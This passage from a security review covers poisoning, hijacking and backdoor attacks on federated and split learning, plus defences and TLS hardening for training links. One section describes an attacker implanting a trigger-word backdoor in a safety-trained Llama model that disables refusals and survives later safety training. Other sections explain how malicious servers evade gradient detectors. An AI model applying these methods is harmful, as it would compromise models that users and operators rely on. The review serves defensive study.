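It is unclear how much of this is really a backdoor, because a pattern optimised to look like another class can fool a network that nobody has poisoned. Zeng and colleagues tested altered prototypes with the older triggers, which gave 62% on MNIST, and then with the optimised triggers. Their comparison does not include a test of the optimised triggers with unaltered prototypes, which would show how much the poisoning adds.

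An outsider could alter prototypes, or their average, on an unprotected link. Choosing a useful alteration is harder because it depends on how the clients' networks represent triggered images, and the clients do not send those networks over the link. Someone must also add the trigger to the images that honest clients later classify. An outsider could therefore easily disturb the prototypes but could not carry out the BAPFL attack as tested.

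### Why a check on direction may miss BAPFL

PPFPL, the system by Zhang and colleagues, checks the content of prototypes. Two servers that must not collude work on encrypted prototypes. They reject any that don't have length 1, average the rest and measure the cosine similarity between each prototype and the average. This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Prototypes whose similarity is below a threshold get no weight. Zhang and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

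The PPFPL paper reports tests against clients that scramble their features or labels, and gives accuracy but no attack success rate. With a fifth of the clients scrambling features, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83% in one setting, compared with 38% to 63% for four other defences. But accuracy remained high even when 80% of clients were malicious, and it fell only a little when the servers skipped PPFPL's check and took a plain average. Honest clients learn mostly from their own data, so these results are weak evidence that the check works, and they don't show whether it would stop a backdoor.

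There is reason to doubt that it would stop BAPFL. A dishonest client in BAPFL takes the prototype of its triggered images and sends its mirror image on the other side of the shared prototype. Suppose the shared prototype is (1, 0) and the triggered images average (0.8, 0.6). The client sends

(0.8, −0.6)

Suppose the shared prototype is (1, 0), the triggered images are at (0.8, 0.6), and one malicious client sends (0.8, −0.6). This vector has length 1 and the same cosine similarity to the shared prototype as the triggered images, 0.8, so it would pass all three thresholds that Zhang and colleagues tried (0, 0.2 and 0.5). If nine honest clients send (1, 0), the new average is (0.98, −0.06), and the shared prototype's distance from the triggered images grows from 0.63 to 0.68. The attackers can repeat this every round.

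No one has tested BAPFL against PPFPL, but Zeng and colleagues tested it against FedPD, which also uses cosine similarity to assess prototypes. On MNIST, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time when 10% of clients were dishonest, and 79% of the time when 40% were.

### A backdoor in authentic messages

In pipeline training, a dishonest worker can plant a backdoor without falsifying any message. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a small version of Llama 3.2, a public language model with safety training. Four machines each held a quarter of the model's layers and trained it further on conversations about finance. The dishonest machine held the second quarter and saw neither the input nor the output text.

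Before the joint training began, the attacker took its own copy of the public model and trained only the layers it would later control, so that the model would refuse dangerous requests unless a certain word was present. During the joint training, it gradually added the resulting change to its real layers. The other machines continued to train as usual, and the loss on validation text was almost the same as without the attack.

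Ersoy and colleagues used another model to judge whether the responses to dangerous requests were safe. The trigger word reduced the share of safe responses from 80% to 6%. They then gave the finished model more safety training. The backdoor still worked for over 60% of the requests when the attacker had added the change gradually, but the training removed it when the attacker had added the whole change at the start.

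The experiment covers one small model and one training task. The attacker also had to know which public model the group would use and which layers it would receive, but an attacker could learn both fairly easily in an open project where volunteers train a public model.

Encryption and authentication would not have helped, because every message was authentic and contained the true output of the machine's layers. The fault was in the weights, which were never sent over the network. Having a second worker repeat the calculation with clean weights would reveal a mismatch, and SENTINEL's comparison between workers might also reveal one, but Ersoy and colleagues left defences to future work.

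An on-path attacker could not mount this attack, because it has no access to the machine's weights. It could try to change the activations in transit to match what the altered layers would have produced, but it would need to know the layers' current weights and change every message. Once it stopped, the machine's layers would still be free of the backdoor, though later layers might have learned something from the false activations.

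## Assessing the risk from altered gradients sent back to clients

In split learning, whoever controls the returned gradient decides what the client's half of the model learns. In the basic form, the client has neither the server's layers nor the loss, so it applies whatever gradient it receives. In the toy model above, one inserted gradient moved the client's weight away from a value that gave a perfect answer. An attacker who replaces every gradient can train the client's half for a different task.

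In all the experiments below, the attacker is a dishonest server.

### Feature-space hijacking

*Unleashing the Tiger*, by Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, introduced the best-known attack of this kind. The server ignores the task the clients chose and sends back gradients that train the client's half of the model to produce representations from which the server can reconstruct the clients' data. Unlike passive reconstruction, which doesn't interfere with training, this attack changes the client's weights.

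The server needs unlabelled data of the same general kind as the client's, such as other photos of faces. It doesn't need to know the design or weights of the client's layers, or even the task. It trains an encoder, which turns its own photos into representations, and a decoder, which turns those back into photos. It also trains a discriminator, D, which estimates the probability that a representation came from the encoder and not from the client. In place of the real gradient, the server returns the gradient of

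log(1 − D(z))

where z is the client's activation. This loss is −0.11 when D gives a probability of 10% and −2.30 when it gives 90%. A client that lowers the loss therefore learns to produce activations that D mistakes for the encoder's. Once the two kinds of representation overlap, the decoder also works on the client's activations.

The attack produced accurate copies of handwritten digits and clothing pictures within about 1,000 training steps, and of celebrity faces within about 3,000. It worked almost as well when the server's faces came from a different collection with other ages and ethnicities. To infer only one fact about each photo, the server could replace the decoder with a classifier. In tests on faces, the classifier inferred gender with more than 90% accuracy.

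Some obvious precautions do little against this attack. Splitting the network at a deeper layer barely changed the final reconstruction error across the four depths that Pasquini and colleagues tried, although it can hide images from a server that follows the protocol. In U-shaped split learning, where the client computes the loss itself, the server can hide the attack by training a decoy network whose outputs give the client a low loss, while the client's first layers follow D. Clients can also penalise activations that resemble their inputs, but the server overcame even a very heavy penalty by multiplying its false gradient by 25.

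### SplitGuard

A client can't see the server's loss, but it knows its own labels, which the hijacking loss doesn't use. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) uses this to test for hijacking. The client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. An honest server returns unusual gradients for that batch because the labels contradict what the model has learned, while a hijacking server returns much the same gradients as before. The client discards the gradients from these fake batches so that they don't affect its own layers.

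The client compares the fake gradients with the regular ones by angle, θ, and by difference in average length, d. It also splits the regular gradients at random into two groups and compares those with each other, which shows how much gradients differ anyway. The raw score is

S = (θ₁d₁ − θ₂d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

where θ₁ and d₁ compare fake with regular gradients, and θ₂ and d₂ compare the two regular groups. Suppose θ₁ is 1.2 radians, d₁ is 0.5, θ₂ is 0.2 and d₂ is 0.1. Then S is 0.58 / 0.6, or about 0.97. A squashing function turns this into a final score of 0.999. If the fake gradients look just like the regular ones, S is about 0 and the final score 0.5. In the experiments, scores below 0.9 counted as suspicious.

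The table compares two rules for raising an alarm. The fast rule uses only the latest score. The voting rule averages the scores in groups of five and raises an alarm if most of the averages are too low. Both rules caught the attack in all 100 runs on every dataset. Detection times are given as fractions of the first pass through the data.

| Dataset | False alarms, fast | Detection, fast | False alarms, voting | Detection, voting |
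|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 12% | 11% | 65% |

The fast rule stopped the attacker while its reconstructions were still little better than noise, but on CIFAR-100 it would also have stopped nine in ten honest training runs. A model that has learned little fits true labels no better than random ones, so an honest server looks dishonest early on. Waiting reduces false alarms but gives a real attacker more time.

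### Gradients Scrutinizer

*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a server can evade SplitGuard by training a separate honest model, using it to spot falsely labelled records, and returning honest gradients for those records only.

The detector Gradients Scrutinizer sends no fake labels that the server could spot. It relies on classification tending to produce similar gradients for records of the same class. For example, if a model gives each of three classes a probability of one third, and the activations are the class scores themselves, the gradient is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) for a cat and (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) for a dog. Two cats have a cosine similarity of 1, and a cat and a dog have −0.5. The contrast is smaller with more layers in between, but honest training still separates same-class pairs from mixed pairs, which hijacking mostly does not do.

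At each step, the client measures the gap between the average similarities of the two kinds of pair and how much their ranges overlap. It also measures how smoothly the averages change over time, since hijacking tends to make training less stable. It then combines the three measures into one score. Fu and colleagues chose the settings on Fashion-MNIST and kept them for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. On all four datasets, the detector caught hijacking at step 59, the earliest step it could decide, and before the server could reconstruct anything recognisable.

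Fu and colleagues also tried four attacks by a server that knows the detector, and the detector caught all four. In one, the server mixed 80% honest gradient with 20% hijacking gradient. On two datasets, this mixture looked honest at first, but the honest part shrank as the model learned to classify. The hijacking part then dominated, and the detector caught it.

These results are encouraging, but the detector needs class labels, so it can't be applied directly to a model that predicts a quantity such as a price. Scores were less reliable with batches of 16 than with batches of 64, and uneven data also made them less reliable in one of two tests, though detection still worked. The paper's proof that hijacked gradients have the same average for every class is unsound, so the case for the detector rests on the experiments. The proof relies on the hijacking loss containing no label, but cats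 and trucks produce different activations, so D can respond to them differently without labels.

### Hiding the activations from the server

A different approach withholds the activations the server needs for hijacking. *Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024) uses function secret sharing, which splits a function into two shares whose outputs add up to the original output. In a simplified example, 3x is split into 10x and −7x, and someone who holds only 10x can't tell that the original was 3x. The client adds a random mask to its activation and sends the masked version to two servers, each of which holds one share of the remaining calculation.

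On MNIST, the model reached more than 96% accuracy, compared with 99.29% for an ordinary unsplit version. The method more than halved communication and trained more than seven times faster than secret sharing for the whole model. *Split Happens*, a related system from 2025, leaves the last layer with the client as well.

The security proof assumes that the two servers don't collude and that a corrupted server still follows the protocol. Hijacking breaks the protocol, so the proof doesn't cover the attack it is meant to rule out. The mask should still make hijacking much harder, because a single server can't train D without seeing real activations. But it doesn't protect the gradient's integrity. The client adds the two servers' shares to get the gradient, so any error a server adds to its share also ends up in the gradient. An outsider who can read both servers' unencrypted messages may learn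 as much as two colluding servers.

### The dispute over backdoors

Hijacking lets a server steal the client's data. It is less clear whether the server can also plant a backdoor in the client's half of the model, because the client never trains on an image that contains the trigger.

*On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, by Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, tested two ways for a server to plant a backdoor. In the first, the server trains a stand-in client on images with a trigger and mixes the stand-in's loss into the loss used to compute the returned gradient. In the second, the server trains a network that turns clean activations into triggered ones, and passes half of the incoming activations through it. The second method failed almost completely. The first reached 100% success on MNIST in its best set-up but did poorly in most tests on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10,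 and it was generally less effective when the network was split at a deeper layer. Tajalli and colleagues concluded that split learning is highly resistant to backdoor attacks by the server.

They explain the failure with the chain rule. The client multiplies the returned gradient by a factor that depends on its own clean input, so the server can't reproduce the update that a triggered image would have caused. They think MNIST was an exception because its images are so simple that the trigger survives a few layers that weren't trained for it and reaches the server's half, which already contains the backdoor. The chain-rule argument shows that the server can't copy ordinary data poisoning exactly, but it doesn't rule out that some other series of updates would work.

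A year later, *Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported success rates of 92.8% on MNIST, 97.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 91.8% on CIFAR-10. During normal training, the server also trains a stand-in for the client's layers on a small dataset that includes triggered images. It keeps its own half of the model fixed at first, to push the stand-in towards representations that this half can already use, and then fine-tunes both together. Finally, it uses a discriminator, as in hijacking, to pull the real client towards the stand-in, and mixes in the real task's gradient to preserve accuracy.

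*IBAS* (Xi, Peng and Tang, 2025) alters the gradients indirectly, by changing the activations used to compute them. The server trains a stand-in for the client's model and runs photos containing a trigger through it to produce activations. In each batch of 32, it replaces one real activation with one of these and attaches the attacker's chosen label, then computes the loss and gradient as usual. With a small patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 96.9% of CIFAR-10 photos, and accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 86.2%. With another trigger, the success rate reached 99.7%.

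| CIFAR-10 | Tajalli and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Xi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the client's layers | Known | Unknown | Inferred during training |
| Attacker's own photos | 6,250 to 25,000 | 2,500 | 10,000, fewer in some tests |
| Labels of the clients' data | Known | Known | Known |
| Best reported success | 79% | 92% | 99.7% |

Extra knowledge doesn't explain the disagreement, because the attackers in the later papers knew less and did better. The difference in method probably explains it. Both later attacks fit the stand-in to the server's current half, and Yu and colleagues also train the client to imitate it. This may be why their attack worked slightly better on CIFAR-10 when the client held more layers, while the earlier one usually worked worse.

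Success rates can be misleading without accuracy figures, because an attack can score highly by breaking the model instead of hiding a backdoor in it. When Xi and colleagues reran Chronic Poisoning, it succeeded 84% of the time but reduced accuracy to 39%, which any user would notice. Yu and colleagues had reported a smaller drop in accuracy, from 93.9% to 88.2%. The networks and settings differed, and a rival team did the rerun, so neither figure establishes how the attack would perform elsewhere. In the same comparison, the activation-changing network from 2023 succeeded 92% of the time, but accuracy was 10% because the model gave almost every photo the attacker's answer.

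It is also unclear how much of the IBAS backdoor is in the client's half of the model, because Xi and colleagues don't test the two halves separately. The client applies the gradient for a replaced activation to one of its own clean photos, so it still never learns from the trigger directly. The server's half may account for most of the backdoor, as Tajalli and colleagues suspected on MNIST.

They argue that IBAS would escape both SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer, because it uses no discriminator and most of each batch trains normally. This is plausible but untested. Checks on gradients would miss the "stealthy backdoor attack" that Khan and Michalas describe, because the server adds the trigger to its own layers after training and doesn't alter the gradients.

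### What an on-path attacker would need

Of these attacks, hijacking would be the easiest for an outsider to copy. The false gradient depends only on D and the client's activation, so an outsider does not need the server's layers or the labels, and can train D with intercepted activations and public photos. Pasquini and colleagues point out that when several parties each hold part of a model, any of them can discard the gradient it receives and pass on a false one. An on-path attacker on an unprotected link could do the same, though nobody has tested this. The attacker would have to replace nearly every gradient for hundreds or thousands of steps and compute the false ones fast enough not to stall the training.

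The outsider would have one advantage over a dishonest server in evading SplitGuard. The server must train an honest model to get convincing gradients for the fake records, while the outsider receives honest gradients from the real server and can pass some on unchanged, though it would still have to work out which records are fake. However, the real server keeps trying to learn the task from hijacked activations, so its loss may look odd and hint at the attack. That hint could be faint, because activations that are good enough to rebuild a photo usually contain enough information to classify it.

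Backdoors are harder for an outsider to plant. Chronic Poisoning requires the attacker to fine-tune the server's half of the model, which an outsider can't do. For IBAS, an outsider could replace activations and labels on their way to the server and leave the rest to the server's normal training. But the outsider would need a stand-in model that matches the client's, and the published method trains one using the server's half. An outsider who reads both activations and labels might train a substitute for the server's half, as with passive reconstruction. In U-shaped split learning, the outsider would also have to infer the labels.

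### What a client can check alone

A client in federated learning holds the whole model and can measure its accuracy. In split learning, a client could instead train a small classifier on its own activations, but in a test by Erdoğan and colleagues, this check failed to detect a server that trained on random labels. The check assumes that hijacked activations would be useless for the real task. On CIFAR-10, however, the classifier's accuracy was 28.3% after honest training and 28.9% after training on random labels.

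Checking whether gradients depend on the labels works much better, and a client can do it without telling the server. A client that knows the design of the server's layers can also simulate an honest and a dishonest server on its own data to choose the alarm threshold. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard outlier detector instead and reports almost no false alarms when the client has some computing power to spare. According to Liu and colleagues, this detector monitors the gradients as they arrive and can stop an attack early.

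A client cannot use any of these checks to tell whether the server or someone on the network wrote a false gradient. SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer can also miss cruder attacks because both compare gradients with one another. If an attacker reverses the sign of every gradient in a batch, their lengths and the angles and similarities between them stay the same. Neither detector would flag the batch, and the client's half of the model would learn to raise the loss.

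A client can check more if the server cooperates. *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (2025) has each side attach a short cryptographic proof that it computed its part correctly, without revealing its private data. *A More Secure Split* (2023) uses a simpler method against outsiders, adding a timestamp and a signature to each message and having the receiver stop the protocol if either is wrong. An on-path attacker without the server's key could then neither reverse a gradient nor replay an old one unnoticed, but a dishonest server could still sign a false gradient.

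## Securing the connection between client and server

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the standard way to encrypt a connection and detect changes to the data it carries. Web browsers use it for every address that begins with "https". The current version, TLS 1.3, handles activations, gradients and weights as plain bytes, so it protects them all equally well.

### How TLS 1.3 works

A connection starts with a handshake, in which the two machines agree on a secret key and the client checks the server's identity.

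The key exchange lets the client and server agree on a secret even if someone is listening. In a small example, the public numbers are 5 and 23. The client picks the secret number 3 and sends the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. The server picks 7 and sends the remainder for 5⁷, which is 17. The client then raises 17 to the power of 3, the server raises 10 to the power of 7, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 14, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 10 and 17 but not the secret numbers. Trial and error would reveal them here, but it is impractical against TLS, which uses far larger numbers, usually on an elliptic curve.

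The key exchange alone doesn't stop an attacker who can alter messages. Suppose the attacker picks 5 and sends each side the remainder for 5⁵, which is 20, instead of the real value. The attacker now shares the secret 19 with the client and 21 with the server. It can decrypt every message, change it and encrypt it again for the other side.

The certificate check prevents this. A certificate is a file in which an organisation the client trusts, called a certificate authority, confirms that a public key belongs to a particular server. The server uses the matching private key to sign everything the two sides have sent so far. In the example, the server signs a handshake in which it sent 17, but the client received 20. The signature doesn't match the messages the client sent and received, so the client ends the connection.

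After the handshake, TLS divides the data into records of up to 16 KiB. For each record, the sender computes a 16-byte authentication tag from the encrypted data, the key and the record's sequence number. The receiver counts the records itself, recomputes the tag and compares the two tags.

Without the tag, an attacker could drastically change a value by flipping a single encrypted bit. The usual TLS ciphers combine each bit of the data with one bit of a secret stream, so flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit of the original. If a 4-byte value holds 0.5, flipping its first bit gives −0.5, and flipping its second gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. With the tag, the attacker would also have to guess the new tag, with a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success. When the guess fails, the receiver discards the record and closes the connection, so the server never trains on the altered value.

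| What the attacker tries | What stops it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Encryption with the exchanged key | The attacker learns only sizes and timing |
| Pose as the server | Certificate and signature | The client ends the connection |
| Change a record | Authentication tag | The receiver closes the connection |
| Replay or reorder records | Sequence number, which makes the tag wrong | The receiver closes the connection |
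| Block or delay traffic | Nothing in TLS | Training stalls |

TLS 1.3's replay protection does not fully cover early data, an optional feature that lets a returning client send data before the handshake finishes. An attacker may be able to replay that data on a new connection, so training systems should leave the feature off.

Retries create the other gap. If an attacker cuts the connection after the server has processed a batch but before the client gets the reply, the client may reconnect and send the batch again. TLS treats the resent batch as new data, so the server trains on it twice unless each message carries a step number that the server checks.

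### Proving who the client is

Ordinary TLS authenticates only the server. An outsider who can't change a hospital's messages can therefore still open a separate connection to the server, claim to be the hospital and act as a dishonest client.

With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs the handshake. P2PFL's *Communication Encryption with Mutual TLS* explains that a library for federated learning without a central server needs this because every machine both opens and accepts connections, so checking only one side would let impostors in. Each machine therefore has two certificates, one as client and one as server, and refuses any connection whose certificate does not come from the shared certificate authority.

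A system that uses ordinary TLS can also identify clients by their signatures. Each client signs its requests with its own private key, and the server checks the signatures against a list of known public keys.

### Settings in Flower, FLARE and OpenFL

These three frameworks mainly exchange model weights, but the same settings would protect representations in a system built on them.

A basic Flower guide starts the server (SuperLink) and clients (SuperNodes) with the option `--insecure`, meaning without TLS. Flower's *Enable TLS connections*, which covers version 1.37, builds on that guide. To turn TLS on, the operator gives the server a certificate and gives each client the certificate authority's certificate to check it against, but the clients get no certificates of their own.

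In Flower 1.26, clients sign each request together with a timestamp, according to *Authenticate SuperNodes*. This prevents impersonation and replay, but any client may connect in the automatic mode. The server can verify that two requests came from the same key, but not that the key belongs to a hospital. To admit only registered keys, the operator must start the server with `--enable-supernode-auth`.

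Flower also has internal connections between its processes. Since version 1.37, the server's internal connections have used its main TLS settings, but a client needs a separate certificate for its own. Without that certificate, the client's internal connections are unencrypted, and Flower advises keeping them inside a trusted network.

An attacker who alters clients' weights on an unprotected Flower connection could reduce the model's accuracy. Castiglione, Loia and colleagues simulated such an attacker between the clients and the server in *PQ-FLCom* (June 2026). Ten clients trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 rounds, five at a time. Accuracy averaged 93.1% over the rounds without an attack, 60.6% when the attacker altered a random 30% of the uploads in each round, and 27.3% when the attacker altered all of them. The simulation changed the weights inside the server's averaging code rather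 than on a real network, but the server would average the same numbers either way.

NVIDIA FLARE uses mutual TLS by default. According to NVIDIA's documentation for version 2.7.0, a project administrator runs a tool that creates a certificate authority and, for each participant, a "startup kit" containing the participant's certificate and private key and the authority's certificate. NVIDIA has since documented version 2.8.0, so operators should check whether the defaults have changed.

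FLARE also has a one-way TLS mode and an unencrypted "clear" mode. The clear mode is meant for servers behind a proxy that decrypts the traffic. NVIDIA's *Communication Security*, for version 2.6, gives a sample configuration in which clients connect to the proxy with one-way TLS and the server uses clear mode. The hospital in the earlier example had the same arrangement, and anyone on the company's internal network could alter its messages. To keep mutual TLS all the way to the server, the operator must configure the proxy to pass the traffic through without decrypting it.

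Every FLARE message also carries the client's name, a token and a signature from the server. The signature ties the token to the name but doesn't cover the rest of the message, although NVIDIA calls this message authentication. The token would stay valid if someone altered an activation on an unencrypted part of the route, and anyone who copied the token might be able to send messages as that client. The token can't replace TLS, so NVIDIA requires operators who supply their own connection to protect integrity separately.

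OpenFL also uses TLS by default. According to Open Federated Learning's *Digital Certificates and PKI Requirements*, each client has a certificate, and the server rejects any client whose certificate name is not on an approved list. A test mode lets all clients share one certificate, so any of them can claim any approved name. Another setting, `disable_tls`, turns off TLS completely. The page gives no version number, so operators should check it against the release they run.

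| | Flower | NVIDIA FLARE | OpenFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | `--insecure` in the basic guide | Mutual TLS | TLS with client certificates |
| Unencrypted option | `--insecure` | "Clear" mode | `disable_tls` |
| Who issues certificates | The operator | The project administrator | The operator's own authority |
| Enrolling a client | Register its public key | Give it a startup kit | Give it a certificate and approve its name |
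| Removing a client | Take its key off the register | Needs an added check, or expiry | Take its name off the list |

Removing a client is the weakest point in FLARE's published procedure. NVIDIA explains how to issue startup kits but not how to revoke them, and the certificates last 360 days. Operators can add their own check when clients register, and they should have one ready before a kit goes missing. In Flower, removal works only if the server requires registered keys. In automatic mode, a removed client can reconnect with a new key.

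### Common mistakes

The worst mistake is to turn off certificate checks, which developers often do to get rid of an error message. The connection is still encrypted and looks normal, but the client accepts any certificate. An on-path attacker can then share one key with the client and another with the server, as in the toy example. If a client checks the authority but not the server's name, any participant with a certificate from that authority could pose as the server.

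Private certificate authorities are also easy to mishandle. OpenFL's scripts create a self-signed authority, meaning its certificate is signed with its own private key. Open Federated Learning warns that trust in this authority depends on guarding the key and distributing the certificate securely. If an attacker replaces the certificate with their own on its way to a hospital, the hospital will trust the attacker's server. An attacker who steals the private key can issue certificates in anyone's name.

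NVIDIA mentions email as one way to send out startup kits, but each kit contains a client's private key, so anyone who reads an unprotected email can pose as that client. The certificate authority signs each kit so that recipients can detect changes. This works only if the recipient already has the authority's certificate from a separate source, because a forged kit could include a forged certificate.

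Tutorial settings weaken security when people copy them into real systems. P2PFL's instructions reuse the certificate authority's password for the machines' keys "for simplicity". Anyone who learned that password while setting up one machine would need only the authority's key file to issue certificates. Flower provides a script that generates certificates for prototypes, but warns operators against copying its method in production or sharing one private key among several services.

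Custom protections can fail in the same way. In Castiglione and colleagues' system, each client signs its weights and sends its public key with them. The server must compare that key with one it obtained securely beforehand, as the paper assumes. If a programmer left out the comparison, an attacker could replace the weights, sign the replacements with a new key and attach that key, and the server would accept the signature.

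### What encryption costs

Measurements of what TLS costs in federated or split training are scarce, but the extra traffic is easy to calculate. A full record carries 16,384 bytes of data and typically 22 bytes of overhead, including the tag. The hospital in the earlier example exchanges 4.5 MiB per training step, which fills 288 records:

288 × 22 bytes = 6,336 bytes, or about 0.13%

Encryption time matters mainly on fast networks. Suppose one processor core encrypts 2 GB per second. It would encrypt the 256 MiB of activations in the earlier language-model example in 0.13 seconds, far less than the two seconds it takes to send them at one gigabit per second. At 100 gigabits per second, sending takes only 0.02 seconds, so encrypting on a single core would slow training down.

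Handshakes can take more time than encryption if the software opens a new connection for every step. With a round-trip delay of 50 milliseconds, 10,000 extra handshakes add more than eight minutes. The software can avoid this delay by keeping one connection open.

Signing messages separately also adds little traffic. Castiglione and colleagues calculate that it adds one signature per client to each round, plus one more. Their signatures are 4,627 bytes each, so five clients add about 28 KB per round, compared with about 45 MB for a single upload of ResNet-18's weights.

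### Key strength in December 2026

Many certificates use RSA, a signature method that is secure only while nobody can factor a large number into its two primes. On 19 September 2026, Weis published the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, found with the AI model Claude (*RSA-896*, 2026). The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

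FLARE's certificates use 2048-bit keys. By the usual formula for the best public factoring method, a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. A 1024-bit number takes only about 30 times as much, which a large organisation could afford. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents at Google DeepMind made attacks on 1024-bit keys cheaper still, but that 2048-bit keys remain secure.

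A certificate authority's key deserves the most protection. In *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) factored the 512-bit key of an authority that the Netscape browser trusted in 1999. The two primes are enough to rebuild the private key. Browsers no longer trust that authority, but an attacker with a current authority's key could impersonate any server or client that relies on that authority.

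On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. Its advice includes moving to TLS 1.3, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

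Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

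The statement doesn't specify an algorithm, key size or protocol, or the resources an attack would require. It therefore gives no reason to think that TLS 1.3 as a whole is broken, though it doesn't rule out a weakness in a key exchange or signature method that TLS connections commonly use.

Outside experts have tried to work out which methods are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, but still accepts RSA. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These include X25519, which is very common in TLS key exchange. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because earlier NSA guidance already specified a larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits. Hurst adds that operators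 don't need to settle the question before acting, which seems right because the remedy is the same either way.

The remedy for the quantum threat to key exchange is X25519MLKEM768, a hybrid of X25519 and the post-quantum method ML-KEM. An attacker must break both to get the key. The hybrid adds about 2.3 KB to each handshake. *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), a guide by the security firm Latacora, cites an estimate that, of the 10,000 most popular sites, about six in ten of those that responded already use it.

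Whether a training framework uses the hybrid depends on its TLS library, so it may not use the hybrid even if browsers in the same organization do. Latacora recommends making a test connection to see which method the two sides choose. Where a proxy or content delivery network decrypts the traffic, operators should check the connections on both sides of it.

Otto reports that in the same week, Anthropic published a result that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the matching post-quantum signature method. But Latacora says the result gives a speedup only on problems much larger than the ones these methods use, and the two companies say the weaknesses in their joint statement are unrelated to this result. The cipher that encrypts the records is not under immediate threat either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on AES,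 the most widely used cipher, but the attack works only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use.

For certificates, Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, with 3072-bit RSA or the larger curve P-384 as a stopgap. A federation that runs its own certificate authority can switch to ML-DSA sooner than a public website can, because it controls the software at both ends. FLARE's 2048-bit keys are shorter than the recommended 3072 bits, although Valsorda would still accept that size where nothing better works.

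### What an attacker can do with recorded traffic

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a better attack exists. In the toy key exchange, someone who kept the values 10 and 17 might work out years later that the client's secret number was 3. That person could then compute the key, 14, and read every activation in the recording. Medical data can stay sensitive for decades, so hospitals have good reason to change their key exchange first.

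Someone who obtains a server's private RSA key, for example by factoring the public key, can pose as that server in new TLS 1.3 connections but can't use the key to decrypt old ones. TLS 1.3 uses RSA only for signatures, and each connection gets its encryption key from fresh secret numbers.

To poison the model by altering traffic, an attacker must break the protection while the connection is open. By the time it closes, the server has already checked the tags and trained on the activations. An attacker who recorded the traffic and later learns the key could produce an altered message with a valid tag, but no machine would receive it.

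In distributed training, a connection may stay open for days. An attack on the key exchange that took one day would be too slow to alter a short web visit, but it could alter the rest of a training session that kept the same connection open for a week. The key update built into TLS 1.3 wouldn't prevent this, because it derives each new key from the previous one. Opening a new connection every hour would help, and the 24 extra handshakes a day would add almost no overhead.

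The operator can keep the current certificates only until attacks on signatures become practical, and replacing them takes time. Besides giving the server a new certificate, the operator must remove the old certificate authority from every client because, as Valsorda notes, authentication is secure only once clients no longer trust any vulnerable authority.

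## Protecting messages that are relayed, encrypted for computation or summed

TLS protects data on a single connection, so a machine partway along the route, such as the hospital's load balancer, can still change what it forwards. An intermediate aggregator can do the same. In a large federation, it combines the updates from one region and sends only the result to the main server.

### Signing relayed messages

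A client can protect a relayed message by signing it with a private key that the relay doesn't have. The client computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message changes, and then signs the hash.

In a toy version of RSA, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Suppose the message's hash is 5. The client raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 14, as the signature. The server raises 14 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 5, which matches the hash of the message it received. If a relay has altered the message so that its hash is 6, the 5 from the signature no longer matches, and the relay can't sign the new hash without the private key.

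Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, recommend signing each training example together with its label. An attacker then has to tamper with the example before it is signed, or work as a labeller. In basic split learning, a client can likewise sign each activation together with its label, so that a relay can't attach the label to a different activation.

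A signature protects only what the sender includes in it. For split learning, that should be at least the following:

| What the sender signs | Attack that this stops |
|---|---|
| Sender | Relabelling a message as another client's, for example when two departments share a key |
| Receiver | Redirecting a message to a different server or training job |
| Round or step number | Replaying an old message |
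| Model version | Combining an update with a different version of the model from the one that produced it |
| Batch and row order | Matching activations with the labels or gradients of other records |
| Tensor shape and number format | Making the receiver arrange or read the same bytes differently |
| Content, including labels | Changing the values |

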